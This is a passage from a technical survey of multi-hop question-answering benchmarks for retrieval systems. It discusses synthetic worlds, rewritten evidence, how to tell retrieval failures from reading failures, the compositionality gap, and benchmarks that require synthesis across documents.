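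The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences. One rule can be applied repeatedly, so "the friend of David" can become "the nephew of the friend of David" and so on. For each question, the software also writes a query in Prolog, a programming language for logic, which works out every correct answer from the facts and from rules such as

nephew(X, Y) ← sibling(X, A) and son(A, Y)

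Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and Y is a son of A. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. The world is consistent because every article and answer comes from the same database. Generating a world of a million people and its questions took less than four hours.

These are GPT-4o's F1 scores on worlds of three sizes:

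| People | All articles in the prompt | One round of retrieval | Searching while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 20.5 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 13.6 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | too long | 10.1 | 36.9 |

Making the corpus a hundred times larger halved the score for one round of retrieval but lowered the searching agent's score by only two points. The longer questions are chains of steps, so a single search rarely finds every article they need. With one round of retrieval, all four models tested scored close to zero on questions of five or more steps.

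A newly generated world is very unlikely to repeat an earlier one. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible friendship networks even before jobs and hobbies are assigned. Gong and colleagues did not test whether this makes the benchmark resistant to memorization. The larger weakness is that every article has the same few kinds of fact in nearly the same words, so a system never has to recognize one relation in different phrasings.

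Roig applies a similar method to business documents in RIKER, which fills templates from a database of invented facts to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The documents share a pool of names, so the agent who closes a lease also appears in the matching sales report. Questions can therefore require counting or comparing across many files, such as how many leases one landlord has. With about 128,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model got 94% of single-document questions right and 81% of cross-document ones.

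### LastingBench: changing the facts in an old benchmark

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, kept existing questions and rewrote their evidence. They first tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on each question, and flagged the question if the model answered it without the passages, failed on a reworded version, or gave the original answer to a version with a contradictory meaning. They flagged 81% of the questions they used from 2WikiMultihopQA, 71% from HotpotQA and 61% from MuSiQue.

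The test probably flags too many cases as memorization, because a model can fail on a reworded question for other reasons. Nine other models correctly answered only 7% to 27% of the MuSiQue questions without the passages.

For each flagged question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning, and an embedding search used that text to find the passages that supported the answer. A language model then wrote several false versions of those passages. In one example, the answer changes from "Dubai" to "Mars". To choose among the versions, Fang and colleagues calculated

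PPL(q) − PPL(q | C)

where PPL(q) measures how surprising the question q is to a model, and PPL(q | C) measures how surprising it is after the model has read the rewritten text C. They kept the version with the highest value and describe it as the one that most contradicts the model's knowledge. But the value is high when the new text makes the question less surprising, so the formula seems to favor versions that fit the question well.

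On HotpotQA, the exact-match scores of all 11 models fell. GPT-4o dropped from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3 from 72% to 42%. On MuSiQue, five models' scores fell, five rose and one stayed the same.

Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of memorized answers. But in SynthWorlds, memory gave no advantage once models had all the gold documents. The models in LastingBench also had the evidence, yet most of them lost 15 points or more on HotpotQA. A more likely cause is that the rewritten facts conflict with other information. A model given a passage that places a famous building on Mars may answer from memory instead, and a passage that nobody rewrote may still state the old fact. Gong and colleagues give an example of the second problem. Changing Mozart's date of birth to 2025 would also require editing an article on Beethoven that mentions that the two may have met.

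Fang and colleagues also tried replacing each answer with a random alternative. This lowered ten models' average score on HotpotQA from 60% to 45%, and their own method lowered it to 41%. Most of the drop under their method therefore came simply from changing the answer.

Rewriting is useful for testing whether a system follows its documents when they contradict its memory, but it is a poor way to measure multi-hop ability, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model relied on its memory instead of the text. Replacing the names with invented ones, as Tao and colleagues did in REALHOP, removes the remembered answer without creating a conflict. Rewritten questions can also leak into training text. Fang and colleagues found that models had a higher training loss on the rewritten data, so they predicted it less well, but they might still memorize it eventually.

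### When a language model writes the questions

HybridRAG-Bench and NeoQA both rely on a language model to write and check their questions, and HybridRAG-Bench also uses one to grade the answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tests whether generated questions lead to the same conclusions as human ones on four document collections. Two of the collections came from a software company, with questions that users had asked. GPT-4o wrote about 100 questions for each collection. Most of these were single-document questions, but generated multi-hop questions carry the same risk of leading to different conclusions from human ones.

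The team ranked several systems with each set of questions and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems form six pairs, so ranking one pair in the opposite order gives τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. When the systems differed only in their retrieval settings, the average τ was between 0.67 and 0.84 for three measures of whether the answer matched the reference. When they differed in the language model that wrote the answers, τ was often near zero and sometimes negative.

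A generated test can thus help a developer choose how many passages to retrieve, but it may lead them to the wrong language model. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's style favored some models. With 100 questions, models of similar quality could also change rank by chance. The generated questions were easier and often needed only one retrieved passage, whereas people's own questions were vaguer and needed more.

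### Comparing scores from different editions

Scores from different editions of a regularly replaced benchmark may not be comparable. Roig tested this by generating four sets of documents with the same settings and running four models on each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each varied by about 1.5 points, Qwen3-Coder-480B by 2.5 and Granite-4-Small by 6.1. The gaps between strong and weak models persisted in every set, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 averaged the same score and each led on two sets. A gap of a point or two between editions is therefore uninformative, even when the settings are identical.

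Nobody can hold the settings constant in this way for real documents, because next year's papers will cover different topics. In HybridRAG-Bench, counterfactual questions make up 18% of the governance set and 6% of the bioinformatics set, and DeepSeek's scores on these questions depend heavily on whether it has documents. A new edition with a different mix could therefore change the apparent value of retrieval even if the systems stayed the same. Reporting scores by question type would reduce this problem, and running older systems on the new edition would largely solve it, at extra cost.

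### Whether results carry over to real documents

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from training. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, turned PhantomWiki into a place for models to practice searching. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and gets a reward for correct answers, on about 55,000 questions about invented people. They trained four small models, with up to seven billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of questions built from Wikipedia. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

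| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 | 29.1 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| After training | 64.1 | 66.7 | 44.7 | 39.1 | 40.6 | 35.4 |

All four models improved on all six sets, so training on template sentences about invented families helped them with Wikipedia text. Some of what they learned may have been basic habits, such as calling the search tool in the right format and keeping answers short. The Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question had more hops, which looks more like a multi-hop skill.

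Kabra and colleagues also trained the models on the same number of real questions, from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-3B had a higher average F1 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue after training on real questions (56.7) than after training on invented worlds (52.2), but it did better on SynthWorlds and FRAMES after training on invented worlds. Training on real questions also widened its gap between real and invented names in SynthWorlds from 8 points to 11, while fictional training closed it. For Phi-4-mini, however, the gap grew slightly after fictional training, from 7.0 points to 8.4.

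Invented worlds can also contain shortcuts. Some training questions added conditions, such as asking for a friend whose hobby is reading. Models trained on these questions learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare hobby or job led straight to the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on the real benchmarks than models trained on chains without added conditions.

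Training gains do not establish whether a fictional benchmark ranks systems in the same order as a real one, but Kabra and colleagues' scores allow a small check. The four trained models rank in the same order on the invented-name version of SynthWorlds as on its real-name version, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FRAMES. On 2WikiMultihopQA, two of them change places. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four small models, and SynthWorlds, unlike PhantomWiki, keeps the structure of real facts. Roig claims only that a system that cannot extract known facts from clean invented documents will fail on real ones, not that a system that succeeds on invented documents will also succeed on real ones.

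## Telling failures to find evidence from failures to combine it

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question may mean that the retriever missed a document, or that the reader had every document but failed to combine the facts. The first failure calls for better search and the second for a better reader, but an overall score counts both the same way. To tell them apart, researchers vary the text the reader receives and measure how the score changes.

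### Scoring the same reader three times

The basic test keeps the questions, reader, prompt and scoring rule fixed and changes only the text:

1. End to end (E). The system searches, and the reader answers from whatever the search returned.
2. Gold among distractors (D). The reader gets all the gold evidence, mixed with distractors.
3. Gold evidence only (G). This gives the gold-evidence score.

The points that the system loses then split into three parts:

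100 − E = (100 − G) + (G − D) + (D − E)

The reader loses 100 − G points even when given exactly the right text. Distractors lower the score by another G − D points, and having to search for the text lowers it by a further D − E.

*PRISM* gives all three scores for GPT-4o on MuSiQue. Its F1 was 50.9 with the gold evidence, 29.4 with all 20 supplied passages, and 41.8 with the passages that the PRISM system selected from those 20. That gives

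58.2 = 49.1 + 21.5 − 12.4

The largest loss, 49.1 points, occurs even when GPT-4o has only the gold evidence. Adding the distractors lowers the score by another 21.5 points. The search term is negative because PRISM starts from the same 20 passages and discards most of them, which recovered more than half of the points lost to the distractors. For a system that searches a large corpus, this term is usually positive, since the search can miss evidence that is always present in condition 2.

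PRISM still scores 9.1 points below the gold-evidence score. It kept about six passages per question, which contained 83% of the gold evidence but were about half distractors, so missing evidence and leftover distractors could both be responsible. To separate the two causes, a researcher could replace some of the distractors with the missing gold passages and score again. Any rise would come from the missing evidence. The same swap is a good way to build condition 2 for a large corpus, because the distractors are passages the retriever returns.

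Not all of the 49.1 points were lost through failures to combine facts. People scored an F1 of 78.0 on MuSiQue in 2021, so faulty questions and strict scoring probably account for a good part of the loss. GPT-4o also answered without seeing any examples of the expected format. Such details of the set-up can affect scores more than the choice of model. With gold evidence on MultiHop-RAG, GPT-4o got 57% in the *PRISM* tests, while the older GPT-4 got 89% in Tang and Yang's. The three scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set-up.

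### Sorting the wrong answers

Averages can hide failures that cancel out, such as a question that the reader gets right by luck after a poor search but wrong with the gold evidence. Researchers can instead check, for each wrong answer, whether the search found all the gold evidence. The table shows these results for GPT-4o with PRISM's selected evidence. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which for MuSiQue fit a sample of 263 questions, although the paper describes samples of 500.

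| | Wrong when the evidence was complete | Wrong when some was missing | Share of wrong answers with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 85 of 249 (34%) | 144 of 251 (57%) | 37% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 84 of 271 (31%) | 173 of 229 (76%) | 33% |
| MuSiQue | 97 of 164 (59%) | 84 of 99 (85%) | 54% |

Thus about a third of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA and about half of those on MuSiQue came despite perfect retrieval. Answers were counted as wrong if they failed exact match, so some of these were right but worded differently, which overstates the share of errors due to the reader model.

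The conclusion of *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* is the opposite, as its title states. That study used MultiHop-RAG without the null queries and compared two conditions. In one, a model read every article that contained gold evidence plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. In the other, an embedding search picked chunks from all 609 articles, and the model got the top K. These are the percentages of 50 queries that each model answered correctly when it also had to cite its evidence:

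| | Full articles, gold included | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 60 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 48 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 44 | 66 |

Three open-weight models, tested on 200 queries, also did better with the full articles than with ten chunks, by 13 to 36 points.

Missing evidence explains much of this gap. The top ten chunks contained at least one piece of gold evidence for 82% of the 2,255 answerable queries, but all of it for only 19%. With 200 chunks, the search found all the gold evidence for 90% of the 50 queries, and the three models closed 62% to 76% of the gap.

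The design does not isolate the reader, however, because it has no gold-only condition, and the researchers acknowledge that the two conditions draw on different pools of text. The top ten chunks held all the evidence for 14 of the 50 queries, but GPT-5 answered 30 correctly, so at least 16 of its right answers came without complete evidence. MultiHop-RAG's yes/no questions and questions that can be answered from one article probably account for many of these.

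Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how often the search succeeds. Let c be the share of questions for which it finds all the evidence, w₁ the reader's error rate on those questions, and w₀ its error rate on the rest. The share of wrong answers with complete evidence is then

c·w₁ / (c·w₁ + (1 − c)·w₀)

On MuSiQue, PRISM's search was complete for 62% of the questions, and 54% of the wrong answers in the table came after a complete search. If the search had been complete for only 19% of the questions, as in the MultiHop-RAG search, the same reader with the same error rates would have had a share of 14%. Its wrong answers would then seem to come mostly from the search, although it would be no better at reading.

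The actual figure for PRISM on MultiHop-RAG is 13%. It seems to rest on only 31 wrong answers, but it comes from the same model and system that gave 54% on MuSiQue, so the task and the search setting can produce a difference this large without any change of model. A MultiHop-RAG reader mostly compares two stated facts, while a MuSiQue reader has to follow a chain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4o and probably read better, but we don't know by how much, because neither study ran the same models on both benchmarks under the same conditions. The error rate with complete evidence, w₁, is a better basis for comparing readers than a share of the wrong answers.

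### Evidence that the search never asked for

A gold passage can be missing through no fault of the retriever, because a system that searches in several rounds may never issue the query that would have found it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass. A system may mistake William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, for the publisher and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though the corpus contains the passages about Douglass.

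Wei and colleagues call this search drift. To measure it, they kept the retriever, the corpus and the language model (GPT-4o mini) fixed and added a checklist of sub-questions that the system has to settle before it answers. The checklist changes only what the system searches for, so if it leads to a gold passage that the system had missed, the retriever could already have returned that passage. If the system still misses a passage, the cause remains unclear, because an untried query might have found it.

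On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers that lacked a gold passage fell from 382 to 234 with one embedding model and from 383 to 274 with another. The total number of wrong answers hardly changed, falling from 551 to 533 and from 577 to 572. Based on the published shares, reasoning errors with the first embedding model rose from about 50 to 139, and refusals to answer rose from about 39 to 69. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

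Their labelling makes the shift look larger than it was. When the system with the checklist marked a sub-question as settled too early, they counted a reasoning error even if a gold passage was missing. The system without a checklist never marks sub-questions as settled, so they usually counted the same mistake as missing evidence. Some of the 148 answers that left the missing-evidence category may therefore still have lacked a passage. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent, since the paper reports a rise from 44.9% to 50.2%, but 533 wrong answers out of 1,000 would make the second figure 46.7%.

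### Evidence that the reader overlooks

A reader can also miss evidence that it has been given. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested how much this depends on where the evidence is in the prompt. They gave five models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA. The models received 18 documents, two of them gold, divided into beginning, middle and end blocks of six.

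The block mattered much more than the distance between the two gold documents. On MuSiQue, moving both to a different block changed the score by 8.3 points on average, while changing the distance between them within a block changed it by 1.9. These are exact-match scores for two of the models:

| | Both at the beginning | Both in the middle | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 29.7 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
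| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 | 28.2 | 30.1 |

When each block contains one gold document, the score is below the average of the other two scores and close to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, because a model that overlooks either document can't complete the chain of reasoning.

Some of this drop would occur even if the model missed documents independently. Suppose it finds a document at the beginning with probability a and one in the middle with probability b, and answers correctly whenever it finds both. It succeeds with probability a² when both are at the beginning, b² when both are in the middle, and ab when they are split. For Ministral-8B, ab is √(29.7 × 18.7) ≈ 23.6, and for Qwen2.5-14B it is 31.7. The actual scores are about two points lower, so a badly placed document lowers the score slightly more than independent misses would.

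Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models overlooked the evidence or failed to combine it by adding an instruction that named the two gold documents by number. On MuSiQue, this raised every model's score in every position. Scores rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were in the last block, and by up to 12.1 points when both were in the middle. They conclude that the models can combine facts and mostly fail to recognize them among the distractors.

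The gold-only scores suggest a more mixed explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5% with just the two gold documents and 23.3% on average with all 18, so the distractors lowered its score by about 17 points. But it failed on nearly 60% of the questions even without distractors. Strict scoring explains some of those failures. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a softer measure would add 8 to 15 points, which would still leave roughly half of the questions wrong. They treat the instruction's effect as an upper estimate of recognition failures, because cutting the number of documents to consider from 18 to two may also make the facts easier to combine.

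Position had a larger effect on 2WikiMultihopQA's inference questions, such as the one about the grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.0% on these when both gold documents were at the beginning and 10.3% when both were at the end.

Qwen3-8B can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The paper's main text reports that in this mode the model matched or exceeded its gold-only score despite the distractors. On NeoQA, it used about six times as much output to do so. The appendix, however, reports a loss on MuSiQue, even with the gold documents at the beginning. Naming the gold documents still raised the model's MuSiQue scores in this mode by 2.6 to 5.3 points, so it had not been finding all the evidence by itself.

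All of these models are small, and the largest, in a supplementary check, had 32 billion parameters. Position probably matters much less for leading models, at least in prompts this short. The three 2026 models in Tao and colleagues' deletion tests answered 87% of MuSiQue questions correctly with all the passages present, so overlooked evidence can account for wrong answers on at most 13% of the questions.

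### Passages without the needed fact

A retriever can return the gold passage, or a passage that contains the answer, without supplying the fact needed for a step of the question. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, checked for this at each step of MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions. Their system, built on GPT-4.1 mini, broke each question into steps and ran a keyword search for each step. The same model, given a second prompt, then judged whether the passages found so far answered that step.

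The passages contained the answer's text at 59.8% of the 6,404 steps, but the needed fact at only 49.1%. For example, a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* does not help with a question about his birthplace. A retrieval test that only looks for the answer's text would therefore overstate how often the passages contain the needed fact.

Mo and colleagues call it an extraction failure when the search finds the gold passage but the retrieved passages still do not answer the step. They attribute 47% of deficient steps to such failures, but that figure depends on a loose rule for when a gold passage counts as found. The stricter rule checks whether the search found the step's own gold passage. Under it, 598 steps are extraction failures, about 9% of all steps. The other 2,661 deficient steps lacked their gold passage, so extraction failures make up about 18% of all deficient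 steps.

The name is also misleading because the reader usually had nothing to extract. Mo and colleagues searched the rest of the corpus for each missing fact, and in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases no passage stated it. Many of these cases may be faults in the benchmark, like the unsupported links that Bänziger and colleagues found in up to 15% of MuSiQue's chains. Others may be mistakes by the judging model, whose verdicts matched people's on 184 of 200 examples. In 12 of the 16 mismatches, the model rejected passages that people considered sufficient.

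Retrieving again is a good way to confirm which kind of failure occurred. Mo and colleagues fetched 20 candidate passages at each flagged step and used a second model to keep the best three. Accuracy rose 25.3 points where the gold passage had been missing, but fell 0.5 points for extraction failures.

### The compositionality gap

A model most clearly fails to combine facts when it answers every step of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of two-step examples on which this happens.

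Figures for the gap are comparable only if they use the same denominator. If a model gets both steps right on 50 of 100 questions but fails the combined question on 20 of those 50, the gap is 20% of all the questions but 40% of those where it got both steps right.

The GPT-3 tests measured recall from memory, so the gap is little direct evidence of how models perform when given documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap is often a failure of attention, because naming the gold documents restored much of their models' accuracy. But their models had documents to attend to, whereas GPT-3 had to recall both facts.

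Later work confirmed the gap but found that it shrank in some models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* reports it in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models such as GPT-4o on invented facts, so that they could not have memorized the answers. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

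*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, tested models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. One question asked which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Combining facts is easier when a benchmark run allows written reasoning, because the model can write down the bridge entity and use it in the next step.

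Grading errors can also account for part of the measured gap. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models solved the separate steps of mathematics problems but failed the full problem in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22% to 29% of those cases to grading or formatting errors, such as a faulty reference answer. Removing those cases reduced the gap to 24% to 37% of families. A similar review would be worthwhile for multi-hop questions scored by exact match.

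### GRADE: a grid of hops and distance

Another approach is to sort the questions by what makes them hard before scoring the system. Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025), in *GRADE*, do this with two measures. One is the number of hops, from two to five, as a measure of how hard the facts are to combine. The other is the distance between the question and its evidence, as a measure of how hard the evidence is to find:

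D(q) = 1 − min s(q, c)

Here s(q, c) is the similarity an embedding model gives between question q and a supporting chunk c, and the minimum is over all the chunks the question needs. If three chunks have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the distance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The least similar chunk sets the value because the reasoning can't be completed without it.

Lee and colleagues built their questions from news published between July 2024 and April 2025. As in HybridRAG-Bench, the questions follow paths through a graph of extracted facts, with about 200 questions for each number of hops. They divided the questions into a four-by-four grid, by number of hops and by quartile of distance. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini answered from the top ten chunks, and a grading model marked the answers.

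Lee and colleagues report that error rates correlate strongly with both measures. A developer could use the grid to locate a weakness. If errors rise with distance among questions with the same number of hops, the search is the likely cause. If they rise with the number of hops at the same distance, the reader may be failing to combine the facts.

The two measures are not independent, though, because a longer chain needs more chunks and is more likely to include a distant one. If each chunk had a 20% chance of being far from the question, 36% of two-hop questions and 67% of five-hop questions would have at least one distant chunk. More hops also give the retriever more chunks to find, so a rise in errors down a column could still come from the search. Running the same grid with only the gold evidence would remove the search from the comparison. The cells are also small. About 800 questions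 over 16 cells gives an average of 50 per cell, and a 50% error rate measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

### Matching each failure to a test

Several kinds of failure can produce the same drop in a score, so each needs its own test.

| Failure | How it shows in the scores | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever cannot find a gold passage | Low recall; end-to-end score below the score with gold among distractors | Search with the bridge entity's name, which still misses the passage; then add the passage by hand, which corrects the answer |
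| The search never asks for a gold passage | The same as above | Search with the bridge entity's name, and the same retriever finds the passage |
| The system answers before it has all the evidence | Low recall, with searches left unused | Compare the evidence it had when it stopped with the gold evidence |
| The reader overlooks evidence | Score with gold among distractors well below the gold-evidence score | Name the gold documents in the prompt or move them to the beginning |
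| A gold passage lacks the needed fact | Full recall, but wrong answers from many models even with gold evidence only | Have a person look for each step's fact in the text |
| The reader cannot combine the facts | Low gold-evidence score | Ask each step separately with its passage; the steps come out right and the whole question wrong |
| The scoring rejects a right answer | Exact match far below a grading model's score | Have a person read the rejected answers |
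| A shortcut or memory hides a failure | Right answers despite missing evidence | Ask without documents, and delete each gold passage in turn (the test behind BNR) |

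## What short answers from a few documents leave untested

Even a perfect score with gold evidence shows only that a reader can combine facts in the ways the questions require. Many questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which use few documents and short answers, need little synthesis, in the sense of combining facts from several documents into an answer that none of them states alone. In the Namibia example, one passage states that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, and the other only identifies Nujoma as the person whose successor the question asks for.

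### Six grades of synthesis

This list ranks questions by how much of the answer a system has to work out instead of finding it in a document. The ranking is not a strict order of difficulty, since following a four-hop chain can be harder than comparing two dates.

1. Following a chain, as in "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" All three Wikipedia benchmarks have such questions, and MuSiQue consists almost entirely of chains and branching chains.
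2. Meeting several conditions at once. One FRAMES question is about an airport near the point where the highways US-52 and I-95 meet. HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG also have questions of this kind.
3. Comparing two values. A 2WikiMultihopQA question is about which of two films, *The Gamecock* and *Monster A Go-Go*, has the older director. HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG and FRAMES include comparisons too.
4. Collecting and counting across many documents. Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *FanOutQA*, give the example of which of the five best-selling video games does not feature physical combat. Some FRAMES questions also reach this grade.
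5. Reconciling sources that disagree. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, use a question about the capital of the country that contains Europe's highest mountain. Some sources say that the mountain is Elbrus, in Russia, and others say that it is Mont Blanc, in the Alps. MARCH reaches this grade only in part, because its scoring rewards naming both answers, so a system never has to decide which source is right.
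6. Writing a supported account. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, turn published survey papers into writing tasks, then check the sources that a system's report cites and whether its statements are faithful. AuthTrace and BRIDGE, two benchmarks from 2026, go part of the way with answers of a few claims or sentences.

The best-known benchmarks mostly go no further than comparing values. A model that scores well on one grade may not score well on the next. Training experiments by Kabra and colleagues suggest that the skills are partly separate, since training on chains produced most of the improvement on real benchmarks, while training on comparisons mainly helped with comparison questions.

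### FRAMES and FanOutQA: more documents, one factual answer

About 36% of FRAMES questions need two Wikipedia articles, 35% need three and 16% need four. Only about one in eight needs more, up to a maximum of 15. Krishna and colleagues first had a language model write the questions. More than 30% of the results contained invented questions or answers, and the model struggled to write any that needed more than four articles, so they hired human annotators. Three months later the annotators checked every answer again and dropped the 5.5% that were no longer true.

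Krishna and colleagues added calculations to many FRAMES questions so that remembering Wikipedia would not be enough. One example is how many years earlier the groundhog Punxsutawney Phil would have to have lived to make a prediction in the same state as the US capital. But a model that remembers the facts can also do the calculation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 41% of the questions with no documents and 73% with all the gold articles. About 80% of its errors with the gold articles were on questions that involved arithmetic, reading a table, or a final conversion such as writing a year in Roman numerals. FRAMES would therefore partly measure arithmetic even if the rest of the pipeline were perfect.

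Those scores are out of date. In one run of the deletion test by Tao and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 79 of 81 selected FRAMES questions correctly when given the passages. Its low BNR on those questions also means that the number of articles listed for a question is a poor guide to how many a current model needs.

For FanOutQA, Zhu and colleagues had 379 students write questions that each need at least five Wikipedia articles, and split them into sub-questions, each answerable from a single article. The 1,034 questions they kept need an average of seven articles each, totalling about 172,000 tokens. Models answer them with no documents, with a search tool, or with the needed articles supplied.

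Park and colleagues object that such list questions inflate the number of hops, since each look-up may be easy and independent of the others. That is fair if the aim is to test chains, but getting every item right is a separate difficulty. A system that gets each of seven facts right 95% of the time gets all seven right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

FanOutQA's results cover models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Most of them did worse with a search tool than without one, because long retrieved passages filled the prompt and the models lost track of the question. When the articles were supplied, maximum prompt length accounted for 78% of the variation in scores between models. The evidence for a typical question now fits easily into a leading model's prompt, so these results are a poor guide to how current systems perform.

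FanOutQA's human baseline also shows how much a longer answer's score depends on the grading rule. Fourteen volunteers each answered ten questions with access to Wikipedia. Their answers scored 68.5% on the share of accepted answer strings they contained. The same answers scored 45.2% when GPT-4 graded them without partial credit, and 84.7% when Zhu and colleagues graded them by hand, allowing for typing errors and equivalent wording.

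### AuthTrace: scores by number of documents

*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,099 questions built from 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers, including Lu Xun. Each writer returns to the same themes in the same vocabulary, so many passages resemble the evidence without supporting the answer. Each question comes with quoted evidence, a list of the claims a full answer should make, and the number of documents needed to answer it. A model grades answers from 0 to 3, and the scores are rescaled to 100.

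In the main test, GLM-5.1 wrote the answers. LLM-Wiki is the system by Ming and colleagues, which rewrites the documents as linked wiki pages.

| | One document | Two documents | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,285 | 552 | 262 |
| Score with gold evidence only | 81.6 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| Score with LLM-Wiki | 73.0 | 60.9 | 52.1 |
| Score with HippoRAG 2 | 78.6 | 58.9 | 44.1 |
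| Score with plain retrieval | 72.8 | 43.0 | 32.7 |
| Gold evidence found by plain retrieval (%) | 91.0 | 54.9 | 31.9 |
| Score with no documents | 6.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |

With plain retrieval, the score is 40 points lower on questions that need three or more documents than on those that need one. With gold evidence it is only 12 points lower, so most of the decline comes from retrieval. The 12-point drop is probably a rough estimate of how much synthesis lowers the score, because answers that draw on more documents tend to make more claims, which gives a strict grader more to mark down.

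The bottom row shows the opposite trend. Without documents, GLM-5.1 scored three times as high on the broadest questions as on the narrowest. This is probably because general statements about a famous writer's views earn partial credit on broad questions, while vague answers earn nothing on questions about a detail in one essay. Partial credit therefore allows some of the guessing that short answers with many possible values were meant to prevent.

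LLM-Wiki's lead on the broader questions should be read with some caution. The same four researchers at Tencent built the system and the benchmark, and they generated the multi-document questions from groups of documents on one theme. LLM-Wiki also organizes its pages by theme, which may suit those questions unusually well.

### BRIDGE: many steps in one long paper

*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) tests synthesis within single documents. Each of its 11,857 questions is about one of 262 computer-science papers, and many require combining text with a table or figure. Some require summarizing the whole paper, for example to describe how the types of explanation people give change as a task becomes more subjective. The benchmark also lists the reasoning steps and evidence for each question, so a grader can look for where the reasoning failed.

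A grading model scored answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 4.5 for accuracy and Gemini 3 about 4.0. The number of hops made no difference for ChatGPT-5, which scored 4.55 on two-hop questions and 4.54 on longer ones. The location of the evidence mattered more. ChatGPT-5 scored 4.87 when all the evidence was on the first two pages and 3.94 when the evidence extended to pages 11 to 20. It scored 4.94 on questions about causes and 3.71 on comparisons.

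Gemini 3's accuracy score fell by 1.8 points when it was given the three pages a retriever ranked highest instead of the paper itself. Three pages are often too few for a question whose evidence is spread over several, so the drop mostly reflects the retriever's limit.

### Questions with two readings or a false premise

The standard benchmarks treat every question as having one meaning and one answer, but users' questions are often ambiguous. Park and colleagues classified 2,085 real chatbot queries and found that 647 were multi-hop, of which 277 (43%) were also ambiguous.

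The second ambiguity may appear only after the first. One of their examples is about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang". If the Mustang is a car, the company is Ford and the answer is a truck, the F-Series. If it is a guitar, the company is Fender and the pickup is a part that turns the strings' vibration into a signal. A system that chooses Ford at the first hop will never consider the other meaning of "pickup".

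Park and colleagues used four language models to classify MuSiQue questions as ambiguous or not, and kept only those that all four classified as ambiguous. GPT-4.1 then wrote a clarified question for each interpretation and answered it from Wikipedia. After checks by three other models, 2,209 questions remained, each with two different short answers.

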